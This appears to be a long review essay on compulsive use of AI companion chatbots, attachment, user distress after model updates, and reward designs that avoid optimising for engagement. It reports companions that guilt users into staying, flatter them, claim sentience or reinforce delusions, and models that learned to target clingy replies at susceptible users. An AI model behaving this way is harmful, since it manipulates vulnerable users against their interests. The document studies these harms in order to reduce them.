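Role-play was the most common type of chatbot addiction, according to PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction*. A reward rubric for good fiction could therefore make compulsive role-play worse, even if it never rewarded affection. The methods that helped people stop also seemed to vary by type, and Shen and colleagues suggest that replacing the chatbot with another activity may work best for role-play. Leaving could also be hard. In 2025, Character.AI's account-deletion screen warned users that they would lose "the love that we shared".

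Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, asked whether a companion's role makes a difference. They collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities, identified 8,207 interactions with companions, and grouped these into ten roles, such as soulmate, coach and philosopher. They then looked for signs of behavioural addiction in what users wrote.

Chatbots in the role of romantic partner were associated with use to change one's mood (38 percent) and with strong attachment (15 percent). Damage to relationships and personal goals was more often associated with chatbots acting as coaches (25 percent) and guardians (19 percent). The link with coaches is surprising, but people may ask for a coach because their lives are already in trouble, and a post can't establish whether the trouble came before the chatbot use or resulted from it.

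Neither study can show how common compulsive use is. Shen and colleagues searched for posts about addiction, so every account they analysed was about it. Agarwal and colleagues took posts from the Character.AI community only if they had a popularity score above 25, which probably favours dramatic stories.

### Which criteria are in dispute

Both teams drew on six components of behavioural addiction that the psychologist Mark Griffiths proposed. Applied to companions, several of them are hard to tell apart from affection:

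| Component | What it could look like | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Salience | The companion is on the user's mind all day | So is a new partner |
| Mood modification | The user chats in order to feel better | People call friends for the same reason |
| Tolerance | The user needs more and more time for the same effect | Agarwal and colleagues label this "attachment to chatbot", which is a different thing |
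| Withdrawal | The user is anxious when the app is down | Missing someone feels similar |
| Conflict | The user loses sleep, friends or work | Other problems may have caused the loss |
| Relapse | The user tries to stop and fails | Showing this properly means following people over time |

A happily married person could meet the first four. The last two best distinguish addiction from love, but they are the hardest to establish from a single post.

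*People are not becoming “AIholic”*, a 2025 critique of research on "ChatGPT addiction", argues that calling a behaviour an addiction requires convincing evidence of negative consequences and impaired control, among other things, and that heavy or habitual use does not qualify. By then researchers had built at least four scales to measure such addiction, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. For comparison, the World Health Organization's definition of gaming disorder requires impaired control, growing priority over other activities and continuation despite harm, typically over 12 months.

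Measures of "AI dependence" may also confuse emotional dependence with practical dependence, such as needing a chatbot to write emails, according to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*. Another review, *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, describes research that defines addiction to generative AI as excessive attachment plus difficulty stopping, so a strong bond already meets one of the two criteria.

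Researchers also disagree about the word "attachment". In psychology, an attachment figure is someone a person tries to stay close to, misses when they are gone, turns to in distress (a "safe haven") and relies on for the confidence to explore the world (a "secure base"). *Human-AI attachment* notes that some scholars want chatbot research to use this strict definition. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, Julian De Freitas argues that companions meet all four conditions, but concedes that the evidence for the secure base is the most tentative.

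The evidence that users feel close to their companions is stronger. In one study De Freitas reviews, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a close family member. ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below all their human relationships.

De Freitas adds that users may stay because they feel responsible for the chatbot. A companion that acts hurt when someone leaves appeals to the urge to look after others as well as the need for comfort, so leaving means losing support and abandoning someone who seems to need care. He predicts that this sense of responsibility, measured separately from attachment, will explain why some people replace human company with a chatbot, but this has not yet been confirmed.

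The research supports the claim that some people use chatbots compulsively and suffer as a result. It does not yet justify a separate diagnosis, and it gives no reliable estimate of how many people are affected.

### When a companion changes overnight

When a company changes a companion chatbot for everyone at once, researchers can study how the change affects users. The users did not choose the timing, so a sudden change in how they feel is probably a reaction to the update.

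In February 2023 Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. Adult subscribers outside Italy lost it too, and some took the change as a romantic rejection. Users described their companions as "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized", according to *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026). In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less sycophantic. Unlike Luka, OpenAI announced the change in advance.

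De Freitas and another group of colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts about Replika and ChatGPT from the 30 days before and after each change. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports the main results:

| | Replika, 2023 | ChatGPT, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negative posts before the change | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the change | 38% | 33% |
| Mentions of mental health among posts about losing an attachment | about 20% | about 15% |

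Users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". To find out whether this was grief or ordinary disappointment, the researchers asked Replika users how they would feel about losing their companion, a pet, a car, a favourite app and other things. Users did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed at losing the companion, but they expected to mourn it more than any other technology and less only than a pet.

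This is good evidence that an update can cause real distress. It is less certain how many people are affected, because the researchers counted posts, not people, and upset users post more. A mention of depression in a post is also not a diagnosis. Replika users reacted more strongly, but the two cases differ in what the company removed, how much warning it gave and who was using the product, so the comparison does not show which of these explains the stronger reaction.

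People grieve for good relationships, so distress at a loss also does not show that the relationship was bad for the user. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, a 2026 editorial, suggests looking for people who repeatedly fail to adapt when a particular companion changes, and whose distress lasts or disrupts daily life. It proposes testing whether this pattern is distinct from the strength of the attachment and from an understandable response to loss. A 30-day comparison is too short to identify such people.

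*Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes users who resist updates by writing instructions to restore a companion's old manner or move it to another company's model. When the Soulmate app closed in 2023, some users held digital funerals and described the loss as a breakup or a death.

Making GPT-5 less sycophantic was a reasonable response to the problems with flattery, but some users felt they had lost a partner. Using better rewards to make a clingy companion healthier may also hurt the people the company most wants to help, at least at first. Frequent updates to increase engagement carry the same risk without that justification.

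### Teenagers

In Robb and Mann's survey of American teenagers, 13 percent used an AI companion daily. A third had chosen to talk to one instead of a person about something important or serious, and 31 percent found such conversations at least as satisfying as talking with friends. These figures describe teenagers' use of companions but give little evidence of its effects.

Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2025) provide the closest look at heavy use in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, which analyses posts in a Character.AI forum by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. Many had started using the chatbots for emotional support or creative writing. Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots* says the posts show addiction-like behaviour and struggles to quit. Teenagers who did stop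 had usually recognised the harm, become busier offline or run into new restrictions on the platform.

Character.AI later barred minors from open-ended chats with its characters. *“Death” of a Chatbot* calls the ban much needed, but reports that several users described it as "absolute hell". The ban could have been a natural experiment on whether teenagers sleep better or see more of their friends without companion chatbots. Reactions in the first days can't show this, because relief and new habits would take longer to appear than anger.

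Zhang and colleagues surveyed only adults, as did Folk and Dunn, so the evidence on teenagers consists mainly of usage figures and personal accounts. It shows that some teenagers struggle to stop using companion chatbots, but not whether teenagers are more easily harmed than adults.

### People with existing mental health problems

People who are anxious about relationships seem more prone to problematic use. Petrova (2025), in *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use*, describes a study in which this link was stronger for users who had bonded with the chatbot and saw it as human-like. Shen and colleagues cite research linking depression and anxiety to dependence on chatbots, in which the same people also tended to depend on their phones and the internet. Some problematic use may therefore be due more to the user than to the product.

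*Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and wellbeing, describes a survey in which overreliance on AI friendship apps was associated with loneliness and fear of being judged, but also with users' feeling that the relationship improved their wellbeing. The people who rely on a companion most may be the ones who feel they gain most from it, which helps explain why they are hard to advise.

The evidence on psychosis is thinner, and the possible harm is greater. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) draws on early clinical observations that intensive use may reinforce harmful beliefs in vulnerable people and, in rare cases, contribute to psychotic symptoms. The article is a viewpoint, and such observations cannot show how often this happens or whether the person would have become ill anyway. The start of a psychotic episode may also cause heavy use, such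 as chatting all night.

### What users say they gain

Most long-term users who talk to researchers describe benefits. For *Beyond Human Bonds* (2026), Nikolajczyk, Maier and colleagues interviewed 12 Replika users, who found their companions supportive and non-judgmental. They did not expect the chatbot to need anything in return, and its poor memory bothered them less than one might expect. De Freitas reviews another set of interviews with 14 Replika users, some of whom kept the app open while they worked or talked to it every night before bed. Such routines can be pleasant and harmless, even though they would look like heavy use in a company's data.

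In Robb and Mann's survey, 18 percent of teenagers had used companion chatbots to practise social interactions. The survey did not test their social skills, so it is unclear whether this practice helps them when they deal with people.

The most striking reported benefit comes from a 2024 survey of Replika users, in which 3 percent said the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. Even a small percentage would matter greatly in a product with millions of users, and such reports deserve weight alongside the deaths that have led to lawsuits. But the figure is self-reported, and the survey had no comparison group to show what would have happened if these users had called a friend or a helpline instead. It also could not include users who had killed themselves despite using the app.

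## When does engagement reflect what users want?

Usage data looks much the same whether a user enjoys chatting every night or would rather be asleep. A company that trains a chatbot on engagement assumes that people who keep chatting mostly want to, and there are serious arguments for that assumption.

### The case for trusting engagement

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, an approach known as revealed preference. Someone who returns to a companion chatbot every evening for a year gives up time they could have spent sleeping, watching television or seeing other people, so they presumably get something from it. Ratings and surveys are weaker evidence of what users want, because a user sacrifices nothing by giving four stars out of habit or telling a researcher that they ought to see more of their friends.

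What people say they want can also differ from what they choose once they have tried it. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, asked 228 people to rate the support they would want with a personal problem, either from an AI or from someone close to them. People valued emotional support far more from humans. In another experiment, 500 people had short conversations with three unlabelled chatbots: one that agreed with them, one neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 percent picked the one that agreed. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, not that it gave the best advice.

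Another objection is that it is paternalistic for developers to decide that users should want something better, since adults may spend their evenings on trashy novels if they like. Developers may also misjudge what users come for. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai et al., 2026) analysed 2,468 descriptions of Character.AI chatbots and 2,078 Reddit posts by users of the platform. Much of the use it found was romantic role-play resembling romance fiction, or the exploration of imaginary worlds, rather than a search for companionship. Many of the romantic characters were violent or had power over the user. Some users complained that the chatbots were too sexual, and many that they were not sexual enough. Removing every domineering character for users' own good would take away what many of them wanted.

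These are good reasons for developers not to impose their own tastes, but weaker reasons to train on engagement. They only support training on engagement if users want the same thing in the moment as they do later, and someone who keeps chatting at one in the morning may wish they had stopped when they have to get up at six.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, drop the assumption that people's choices reveal what they want. They compare an online platform to the host of a party where a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl held salad, refilling it would be fine. Like the host, the platform in their model wants only to make its users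 happy, but it can see only what they do.

The model gives each user two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, knowing roughly how the session will go. Once the app is open, the impulsive self reacts first to each item. If the item appeals to it, the user carries on automatically, and if not, the reflective self decides whether to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues had posts and videos in mind, but the model also fits a companion if each item is ten minutes of chat. It needs four numbers:

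- v is the average value of ten minutes of chat to the reflective self, while the user is still getting something out of it.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do with ten minutes, such as sleep.
- q is the chance, after each ten minutes, that the user would still get something out of more.
- p is the chance that the impulsive self carries on regardless.

A session then has two phases. The user gets something out of the first, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, each with a net value of v − W. In the second, only the impulsive self wants to go on. This phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs the user W. Adding the phases together gives

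expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit would be negative, the reflective self never opens the app, and both quantities are zero. The table applies the formulas to five invented versions of a companion, with W set to 1.

| Version | v | q | p | Length | Benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
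| Interesting for longer | 2 | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Slower to get to the point | 1.5 | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Harder to leave | 2 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Much harder to leave | 2 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the changes each lengthen the average session from 50 to 80 minutes. An A/B test that measured only session length would score them equally, although one raises the user's benefit by 60 percent and another cuts it by 60 percent.

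In the last row, the user has quit. As a company makes the original version harder to leave, sessions get longer until p reaches about 0.83, where they last 100 minutes and the user's benefit is zero. If p increases any further, the user gives up the app. So if the company can change only p, maximizing engagement reduces the user's benefit to zero.

Return visits are better evidence of what users want than session length, because the reflective self decides whether to come back. This fits Chai's 30-day experiment, in which the reward model that lengthened conversations most did not bring back the most users. But in the model with a reflective self, a return visit shows only that the benefit to the user is above zero. A user would keep coming back to the version that is harder to leave, even though the original was worth more than twice as much to them.

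Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that engagement can be a good guide under two conditions: no version is very hard to leave, and all versions offer about the same value per item. If p is never above α, and v is always within β of some typical value v₀, then choosing the version with the most engagement costs the user at most

2β × (session length with the version that is best for the user) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

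If α and β are both 0.05, v₀ is 2 and the best session has five items, the loss is at most about 0.6, out of a benefit of about 5. Some companions may meet these conditions, but a companion that hints at a secret whenever the user says goodbye doesn't meet the first one.

The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones. But people sometimes say they want fewer late nights because they think they should, and then enjoy the late nights. The model also assumes that users can predict how much they will get out of a session. It leaves out any effect of past use on what they want later, which matters a great deal for a companion that someone talks to for months.

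### When the companion changes the user's preferences

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment in which 1,364 people discussed personal matters every other day with an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. At the end, people with the agreeable chatbot were less satisfied with their real-life social contacts than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent just as much time with others. The agreeable chatbot seems to have compared more favorably with their friends. People with the neutral chatbot felt better understood by the humans in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, but this gap was only 0.13 points for people with the agreeable chatbot.

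The effect on satisfaction is small, but it complicates inferring what users want from what they choose. If a chatbot makes friends seem less understanding, a user who later prefers the chatbot is judging it by a standard it influenced. Preferences can also shift away from a chatbot. Warm models, for example, lost much of their early lead in appeal over four weeks.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, work out what this means for training. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes a single, fixed reward function. They replace it with R_θ, where θ stands for the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and they let the system's actions change θ. The developer then has to decide which state of mind should score each moment t of an interaction that ends at time H:

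- initial preferences: the sum of R_θ₀ over all moments
- current preferences: the sum of R_θₜ, so that each moment is scored by the person as they are then
- final preferences: the sum of R_θ_H over all moments

To take an invented example, Nadia spends her evenings with friends, and each evening is worth 6 to her. An evening with her companion is worth only 4. If the companion persuades her to stay in, she gets used to it, and from the third evening on it is worth 8. These are the totals over ten evenings:

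| Preferences used for scoring | Nadia sees her friends | Nadia stays in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial | 60 | 40 |
| Current | 60 | 72 |
| Final | 60 | 80 |

Scoring by current preferences favours keeping her in, since two evenings scored at 4 and eight at 8 add up to 72. Of the three methods, this is the closest to training on engagement, because engagement signals record what a user wants at the time. Scoring by final preferences favours keeping her in even more, because her early reluctance no longer counts. Carroll and colleagues think that standard training on human ratings resembles scoring by final preferences, since people rate a reply after it has already affected them.

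Relying on initial preferences protects Nadia, but it also has drawbacks. Suppose that Tom spends his evenings with a companion, which he values at 6 each, and is too shy to enjoy choir practice, which he values at 4. After two rehearsals he would love choir practice and value it at 8. The numbers are the same as Nadia's, and by his initial preferences Tom should be left at home. Carroll and colleagues call this "lock-in". In their own example, a therapy chatbot keeps encouraging a man's unhealthy thoughts because he endorsed them when the developers learned his preferences. Following a person's initial wishes can also make them miserable, for example if someone who longs to be a poet turns out to hate the life.

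Most people would say that the choir is good for Tom and the companion is bad for Nadia. The scores are identical, so they don't support this judgement. It comes from what people know about friendship and isolation.

A system trained on one reply at a time can still learn to produce clickbait, which gets engagement immediately but disappoints users later.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find faults in all of them. The most cautious allows the system to act only if every version of the person, before and after any change, would prefer the result to having no system. This would stop the companion from keeping Nadia at home, but it would also stop it from talking Tom into joining the choir, because the shy Tom objects. In many cases the system could only do nothing. The examples are small and artificial, so they prove that each objective can fail but don't show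 how often it would. Carroll and colleagues still make a strong case that developers must decide which kinds of influence are acceptable.

### What a companion should support

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to decide whether engagement reflects what users want, by distinguishing "socioaffective alignment" from "social reward hacking". A system with socioaffective alignment serves a person's goals even though the two influence each other as their relationship develops. In social reward hacking, a system uses social and emotional cues to shape what the user wants or perceives, which earns it a short-term reward, such as a longer conversation or a better rating, at the expense of the user's long-term wellbeing. Neither the system nor the user has to intend this.

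Their criteria come from a psychological theory that people need competence, autonomy and relatedness, and each need raises a question about a companion.

Competence is the experience of mastering something. A companion that always gives immediate comfort may satisfy the need for competence only superficially. Someone who dreads a conversation with their boss might gain more from rehearsing it than from hearing that the boss is wrong, even if the rehearsal is less pleasant.

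Autonomy means making choices that are one's own. It is hard to judge whether a choice is the user's own when the companion has helped form the preferences behind it. Kirk and colleagues say researchers still struggle to distinguish legitimate changes in preferences from undue influence. They suggest helping users notice patterns in the relationship that those users would reject if they were aware of them.

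Relatedness is the need to belong and feel connected to others. A companion can meet some of this need, but it can also damage human relationships. It can do this directly, by telling someone to leave their wife, or indirectly, by agreeing so constantly that the user becomes less able to cope with compromise and conflict.

Unlike the scores, these criteria can distinguish Tom from Nadia, because the choir gives Tom a skill and some company, while the companion takes Nadia away from her friends. But the objection to paternalism applies again, since the criteria depend on a theory of what is good for people that a contented recluse may not share.

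Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values, which can conflict. A father may want another hour with his companion chatbot at night but also want to be someone who is awake at breakfast. They propose that AI systems should influence users' preferences only in ways that users endorse on reflection and that leave them well informed and free from manipulation.

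The chatbot's influence can also produce the user's endorsement. After two weeks of evenings at home, Nadia might sincerely say that she is happier this way. If she reflects and wishes she had not changed, something has gone wrong, but her approval is not enough to show that the change was good, because it also matters how she came to approve and what she gave up.

### The comparison with novels and games

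Novels and games also aim to absorb people, so an objection to companion chatbots is too broad if it would also condemn most good fiction. A novelist who keeps readers up until two in the morning has done well, and few people would object that the readers were tired the next day. In their review of definitions of manipulation, Carroll and colleagues mention one so broad that it might count a story that plays on the emotions as harmful.

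Adults who role-play usually know they are taking part in fiction, and many write their own characters on Character.AI. Fiction can also be useful to them. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companions, users described invented scenarios as a way to approach painful experiences from a distance.

*YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (Roine, Refsum and Rettberg, 2026) examines chatbots from the perspective of literary scholarship and finds several differences from other fiction. Novels, films and games have conventions that mark them as fiction, but chatbots do not yet. Live-action role-players have safety rules for "bleed", when feelings from the game carry over into ordinary life. Improvising actors build a scene through resistance and tension as well as agreement, while chatbots mostly agree. A chatbot's story ends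 only when the conversation ends.

Roine and colleagues discuss Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who came to believe over three weeks in 2025 that he and ChatGPT had discovered a new kind of mathematics. When he doubted himself, ChatGPT compared him to self-taught geniuses. When he asked for proof, the story became a thriller about broken encryption, and when the authorities ignored his warnings, it became a conspiracy in which he was probably under surveillance. These plots are familiar, but Brooks did not realize that his conversation was following one. Roine and colleagues attribute such plots to training for engagement, but a close reading of transcripts cannot establish that cause. Their cases are also extreme, and some of the excerpts come from lawsuits.

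A companion chatbot also adapts to each user, as a good game master does, and this often makes for a better story. Unlike a serial novelist, who writes the same cliffhanger for everyone, it can try another when one fails to hold a particular user. Adaptation becomes a problem when the system adapts to whatever makes it hard for that person to stop.

The larger difference is that a companion can speak as someone who needs the user. When a character in a novel begs her lover to stay, the reader can close the book without refusing her anything. In a companion app, the user is the lover, so leaving means refusing her. One man interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* sent his companion photos of the terrible meals at his work, and she replied that she wished she could cook for him. He knew she was virtual but still felt she existed. Other companions insisted that they were real.

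Knowing that a chatbot's character is fictional only partly protects users. Training on engagement could weaken that protection further by rewarding claims of sentience, which *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* found were associated with longer conversations.

Depending on the context, the same line from a chatbot can be part of the fiction or pressure on the user to keep chatting. When a chatbot playing a mafia boss forbids the heroine to leave his villa, it gives a fan of dark romance what she asked for. But if it does this because she has just typed that she has work in the morning, it is interfering with her actual night. The comparison with novels justifies only the first reply. Users who choose a story also don't necessarily choose how many hours they spend on it. Many of the Reddit posts studied by Kieserman and colleagues are by users who describe themselves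 as addicted to the role-play they sought out.

### When a chatbot is the best company available

Some people turn to a chatbot because they have no one else to talk to. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied 18 American adults who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, eight of whom kept diaries for four weeks. Participants described therapy they could not afford, long waiting lists, moves that had separated them from friends, and a fear of burdening the people they still had. One wished they had a person to talk to. Participants valued chatbots for being cheap, always available and non-judgmental. Many worried about dependence, flattery and privacy but kept using them.

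Vecchione and colleagues argue that continued use in these circumstances is a constrained choice, not an endorsement. They describe chatbots as filling gaps in mental health care, although companies didn't design them for care and aren't accountable as care providers. Someone who defends engagement could reply that these users know their own situation and that taking the chatbot away would leave them with less support.

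The model of two selves can accommodate both points. Suppose someone has few alternatives, so that W is 0.5 instead of 1. The version that was much harder to leave, which drove the earlier user away, keeps this person for about 107 minutes at a time and gives them a benefit of 4.7, so removing it would hurt them. The original version, which is easy to leave, would give them a larger benefit of 7.5 in a 50-minute session. A company that looked only at session length might mistake the people with the fewest alternatives for its most satisfied customers.

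The study is small, and its participants may be unusually thoughtful about using chatbots. It also cannot establish that companies trained these assistants for engagement. Participants inferred this from the chatbots' behavior, such as ending every reply with a question. One told a chatbot to stop asking questions, and it still had the last word. But the argument about constrained choice does not depend on how companies trained the chatbots. If a clinic closes and its patients spend more time talking to a chatbot, engagement rises even though the chatbot has not improved. Warning these patients about the risks would probably change little, since many participants already knew the risks and had nowhere else to go.

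## Which reward designs would respect users' interests?

Researchers have proposed alternatives to rewarding engagement, and the experiments on warmth and attachment suggest others, but the evidence for all of them is indirect. No published trial appears to have trained a companion chatbot on its users' later wellbeing and then checked whether they were better off. Slingshot came closest with its mental-health chatbot Ash, but the company trained it on predictions of what users would do and did not measure their health.

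Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that companies should offer at least one opt-in mode trained for long-term wellbeing, which existing alignment work does not use as a training target. They would keep ordinary preference training for tasks such as coding and summarising, where users can judge the result immediately.

### Asking users a week later

A company could ask users a week after a conversation whether the time was well spent. It could then train a reward model to predict their answers from the conversations and use the predictions as the reward.

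In a four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm models lost most of their early lead in appeal. A reward model trained on later ratings would therefore still favour warmth, but much less. Asking users whether their time was well spent might give different results from both early and later ratings of appeal.

The main difficulty is credit assignment, or working out which replies led to an outcome. A regular user may receive several hundred replies in a week but give only one answer. Anderson and colleagues use the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. Telling this user once that the other person is probably busy does no harm, but repeating it for weeks can delay an honest look at the situation.

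They describe three kinds of signal that could catch this. The cheapest scores each reply for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping the user to live with uncertainty, although researchers would first have to check that these features predict real outcomes. The most expensive compares whole conversations and favours those that users regret less. A value model costs something in between. It predicts the eventual outcome from the conversation so far, and each reply earns the change in the prediction:

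reward for a reply = prediction after it − prediction before it

For the last reply, the user's answer replaces the prediction. Suppose the prediction starts at 6 out of 10, rises to 6.5 after the first reply and falls to 5.5 after the second, and the user answers 7 after the third. The rewards are 0.5, −1 and 1.5. They add up to 1, which is the user's answer minus the starting prediction.

Errors in the middle cancel out only if training adds up the rewards for the whole series of replies. They then cannot change which series has the highest total reward. This is a simple case of potential-based shaping, which Anderson and colleagues recommend for sparse outcomes. Training on one reply at a time, as Meta does, would use each change separately, including its errors.

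Asking users a week later whether their evenings with the companion were well spent gives the companion a week to influence their answer. Someone who has drifted away from their friends may sincerely say yes.

### Goals that users set in advance

Companies could instead ask people what they want before they start chatting, when they are more likely to answer reflectively than on impulse. A new user might write that she wants company until she knows people in her new city, and that she wants to be in bed by midnight. The judge would score replies against these goals, using the conversation as context. The cliffhanger in the earlier bedtime example would score badly for her, but might score well for someone who had asked for a thriller in instalments on Saturday nights.

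Using a standard that comes from the user answers much of the objection about paternalism. Anderson and colleagues suggest letting people choose a role for the chatbot: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the chatbot disagrees, it should briefly explain why in terms of the user's own goals.

They offer arguments for this design but no experiment. One argument is that a model's training will keep overriding settings and instructions unless it rewards the same behavior. That fits the experience of the participant in Vecchione and colleagues' study who told a chatbot to stop asking questions and found it still had the last word.

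Users can also undermine their own goals. Anderson and colleagues want them to be able to overrule the chatbot, which protects their freedom but lets someone cancel a midnight limit at 11:55. To prevent this, a company could make looser limits take effect the next day. Goals also go out of date, and a system that keeps following them can hold people to what they used to want, as with the shy man who would have come to love choir practice. Some people will write down the goals they think they should have and then resent the chatbot for pursuing them.

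### A cap on dependency

Developers could keep appeal as the goal but limit how much dependency the chatbot may cause in pursuing it:

maximise average appeal, subject to average dependency cost ≤ c

Here the dependency cost is an estimate, from 0 to 1, of how much a reply adds to the user's dependency, and c is the cap. Reinforcement learning needs a single number for each reply, so developers subtract the cost at some weight w:

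reward = appeal − w × dependency cost

Suppose a user tells her companion that she is going out to meet a friend. A clingy reply, "I'll count the minutes until you're back," scores 0.9 for appeal and 0.6 for encouraging dependence. A friendly reply, "I hope you have a lovely evening," scores 0.8 for appeal and 0.1 for encouraging dependence.

| Weight w | Reward for clingy reply | Reward for friendly reply |
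| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

The clingy reply scores 0.1 higher on appeal and 0.5 higher on dependency, so the two replies earn equal rewards when 0.1 = 0.5w, or w = 0.2. At any higher weight, the friendly reply earns more reward. A developer who set w at 0.1 would still train the model to be clingy, even with a dependency term in the reward.

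Developers can adjust the weight w automatically during training. After each batch of conversations, w goes up if the average cost is above the cap and down if it is below. With a cap of 0.2 and a step size of 0.1, w rises by 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.04 per batch while the policy sends only clingy replies. After six batches, w reaches 0.24, the friendly reply earns the higher reward, and w starts to fall. The developers still have to choose the cap, which means deciding how much dependency is acceptable.

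A cap on the average cost could still let the policy send some users only clingy replies. If a clingy reply has a cost of 0.6 and any other reply has a cost of 0.1, a cap of 0.2 allows one clingy reply in five. The policy could spread these replies evenly across users or send them all to the fifth of users who respond to them most. Williams and colleagues' models learned this kind of targeting in simulation, so a separate cap for each user would be safer.

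The hardest part of designing such a reward is measuring harm to users. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether open-weight models could detect 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance in users' messages. The models detected 12 of them satisfactorily in at least one set-up, though some behaviours came from so few users that the result may not apply to other users. Companies could run such models on their own servers, as the researchers did, without sending private conversations elsewhere.

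But these behaviours are warning signs, not measures of harm. They appeared in 9.8 percent of users' messages, and most conversations with them showed no visible harm. Nguyen and colleagues recommend acting on patterns that recur and combine, not on single messages. Calculating a penalty for dependency over several weeks would fit that advice better than calculating it for each reply, but it would bring back the credit assignment problem.

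### Rubric terms for goodbyes, honesty and other people

A judge that rewards narrative appeal could also reward a companion for accepting goodbyes, being honest that it is an AI, and supporting the user's relationships with people. This is probably the easiest design to adopt, because developers only have to change the judge's instructions.

The wording of those instructions matters a great deal. Requiring a character to mention constantly that it is an AI would ruin a ghost story, but the character could still admit it when the user sincerely asks. If the judge rewarded every mention of friends, the policy might end each reply by suggesting that the user call someone, even after the user has said there is nobody to call.

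An early version of the rubric for parasocial attachment in *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) did not reliably separate sympathy from encouragement to depend on the chatbot. The rubric now scores ordinary empathy towards a distressed user as neutral and reserves the worst scores for replies that reinforce dependence. A companion trained on this rubric could comfort someone without losing reward.

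### What the companionship benchmarks found

Developers do not need to write these reward terms from scratch, because several benchmarks already score such behaviour. All have mainly tested general-purpose models, so their results do not show how Replika or Character.AI would score.

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) defines 31 kinds of companionship-seeking behaviour, based on Reddit posts, and uses language models to generate 368 test messages. A judge rates each reply for four traits that reinforce companionship and four that maintain boundaries. The reinforcing traits are flattery or agreement, human-like claims, attempts to keep the user talking, and presenting the AI as better than people. The boundary traits include directing the user to other people and declining to act as a person.

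In tests of four models from 2025, all of them reinforced companionship more than they set boundaries, and their boundaries weakened when users seemed more vulnerable. The models readily corrected users who thought the AI was growing or learning, but were less consistent with users who depended on it. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when users talked about love or friendship, yet it set few boundaries with vulnerable users. A developer who trained on only one of these kinds of conversation could easily miss a problem in the other.

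HumaneBench, a benchmark from the public benefit corporation Building Humane Technology, scores models across 800 scenarios on eight principles, including respect for users' attention and healthy relationships. Rumage (2025) reports in *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?* that all 15 models behaved acceptably on most criteria by default. When testers told them to disregard wellbeing, only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 still behaved acceptably. When asked under that instruction whether it had feelings, Gemini 3 asked if the user felt "that spark" too.

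That result matters for companions because a persona prompt can contain much the same instruction. Someone who writes a possessive boyfriend for a character app may undo good behaviour that the model learned with a neutral prompt. So developers would also have to apply the new rubric terms when training the model to play possessive and jealous characters.

Singh and colleagues went beyond single messages. A language model played one of four users, such as a recently widowed retiree, and gradually treated the chatbot as more human, became more attached to it or grew more dependent on it. It did all three at once in some conversations and none in others. There were 800 conversations of up to 12 turns each. A judge scored every reply from 0 (maintains boundaries) through 1 (neutral) to 3 (actively reinforces the attachment). These are the averages across all conversations:

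| Model | Accepting human traits | Attachment | Dependency | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
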